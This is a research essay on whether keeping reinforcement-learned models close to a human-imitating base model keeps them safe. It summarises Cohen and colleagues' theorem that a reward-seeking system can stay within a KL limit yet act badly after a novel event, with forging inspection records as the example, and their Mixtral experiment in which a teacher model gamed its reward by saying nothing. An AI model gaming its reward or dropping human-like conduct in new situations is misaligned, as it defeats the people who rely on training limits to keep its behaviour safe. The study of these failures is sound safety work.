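In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities. The same month, Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

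In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that running experiments is now easier for these agents than producing research that specialists accept.

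These results show the performance a pure predictor would have to compete with, but not what it could achieve. There appears to be no comparable measurement for a base model conditioned on an expert. The nearest evidence comes from tests that give base models worked examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of the examples can change scores substantially, and that longer ones generally help on MATH-500. On harder problems, examples can restrict how long a model reasons, so the developers leave them out and sample many answers. These tests differ considerably from giving a base model the opening of an engineer's project file and letting it work for 16 hours.

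A fair test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same long tasks, tools and computing budget, with the base model continuing a record of real expert work. Outsiders can run this test on open models, but the leading commercial developers don't release their base models. If the base model did much worse, part of the gap might still come from ending the document early or writing other people's replies, so researchers would need to separate these failures from failures at the engineering itself.

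### Why staying close to a predictor may not be enough

Developers who use reinforcement learning might still hope to keep the safety of imitation by adding a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then reweights texts the base model could already write. If the base model imitates trustworthy people, a model that stays close to it seems likely to behave roughly as they would.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that limiting a system's KL divergence from an imitator of people fails when the system optimises strongly for reward. Part of the reason is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Training pushes the imitator to give a fair probability to everything people do, but pushes it much less to rule out things people never do. Suppose engineers never forge an inspection record, but the imitator gives forgery a 0.1% chance in some unfamiliar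 situation. A new system that matches the imitator in that situation, including the 0.1% chance of forgery, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the engineers.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter explanations more weight. After any event that has never happened before in the system's history, such as the first flood at the building site, there is a way of acting that earns nearly the highest possible reward while keeping the total divergence from the imitator within a limit. That limit depends mainly on how many bits of computer code it takes to describe the event and the reward, and it doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved.

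The proof compares pairs of explanations. In one, the engineer behaves normally. In the other, the engineer behaves normally until the first flood and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit every record from before the flood equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to write, the imitator gives it about a millionth as much weight. A reward-seeking system can adopt the second explanation's behaviour with a one-time increase of about 14 nats in its KL divergence from the imitator (nats are the unit when the logarithms are natural). It can then follow that plan indefinitely without increasing the divergence further.

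More training data barely helps, because there will always be some simple event that has never happened. A tight enough limit on divergence would still block the plan that begins with the flood, but it would also block much useful training. If the base model makes a correct decision once in 1,000 attempts, making that decision certain requires about 6.9 nats of divergence. Three independent decisions of this kind in one bridge project would require about 21 nats, more than the flood plan does.

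Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of the base model played a student, and the system being trained played a teacher. The teacher earned more reward when another program judged the student's replies positive. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then usually said nothing either. The program scored an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the teacher could use most of them at the start and few to stay silent afterwards. With 10 nats, it did so less fully. A language model judge rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%.

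A limit of 10 nats roughly lets the system always do something the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. The base model apparently made silence more likely than it is with real teachers, and training exploited the difference. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the same total limit left silence about as frequent with 10 nats and made it more frequent with 20.

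No computer can run the theorem's ideal imitator, and real networks may weigh explanations differently. The theorem shows that a high-reward plan exists near the imitator, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will find it. The experiment produced a simple bad habit but didn't test whether the best plans for gaining reward are generally simple. The researchers also enforced a fixed limit instead of the usual per-token penalty, because they couldn't tune the penalty to work in their setting.

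Goals often carry over to new situations more easily than behaviour does. This weakens another objection, that a system in a truly new situation should be no better at earning reward than at predicting how people would act. For example, a system can recognise a won game of chess, or a high inspection score, even when it got there by steps no person would have taken. The theorem is most relevant to systems that are good at finding such steps.

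Some developers no longer keep their models close to a predictor. Tang and colleagues used a KL penalty in their first stage of reinforcement learning but removed it in the second because they thought it would restrict exploration. Yue and colleagues, following two earlier projects, left the penalty out of their comparison of training methods. A safety argument for models trained this way can't rely on closeness to a human imitator, even if the imitator is perfect.

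Cohen and colleagues propose measuring how close a system stays to the more cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as this imitator considers the true model of the demonstrator plausible, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A system that stays close to the imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator, and can't do anything the demonstrator would never do.

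Such a system has to pause for help and may also fall short of the best superhuman performance. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend approximating it with several imitators when a mistake could be catastrophic.
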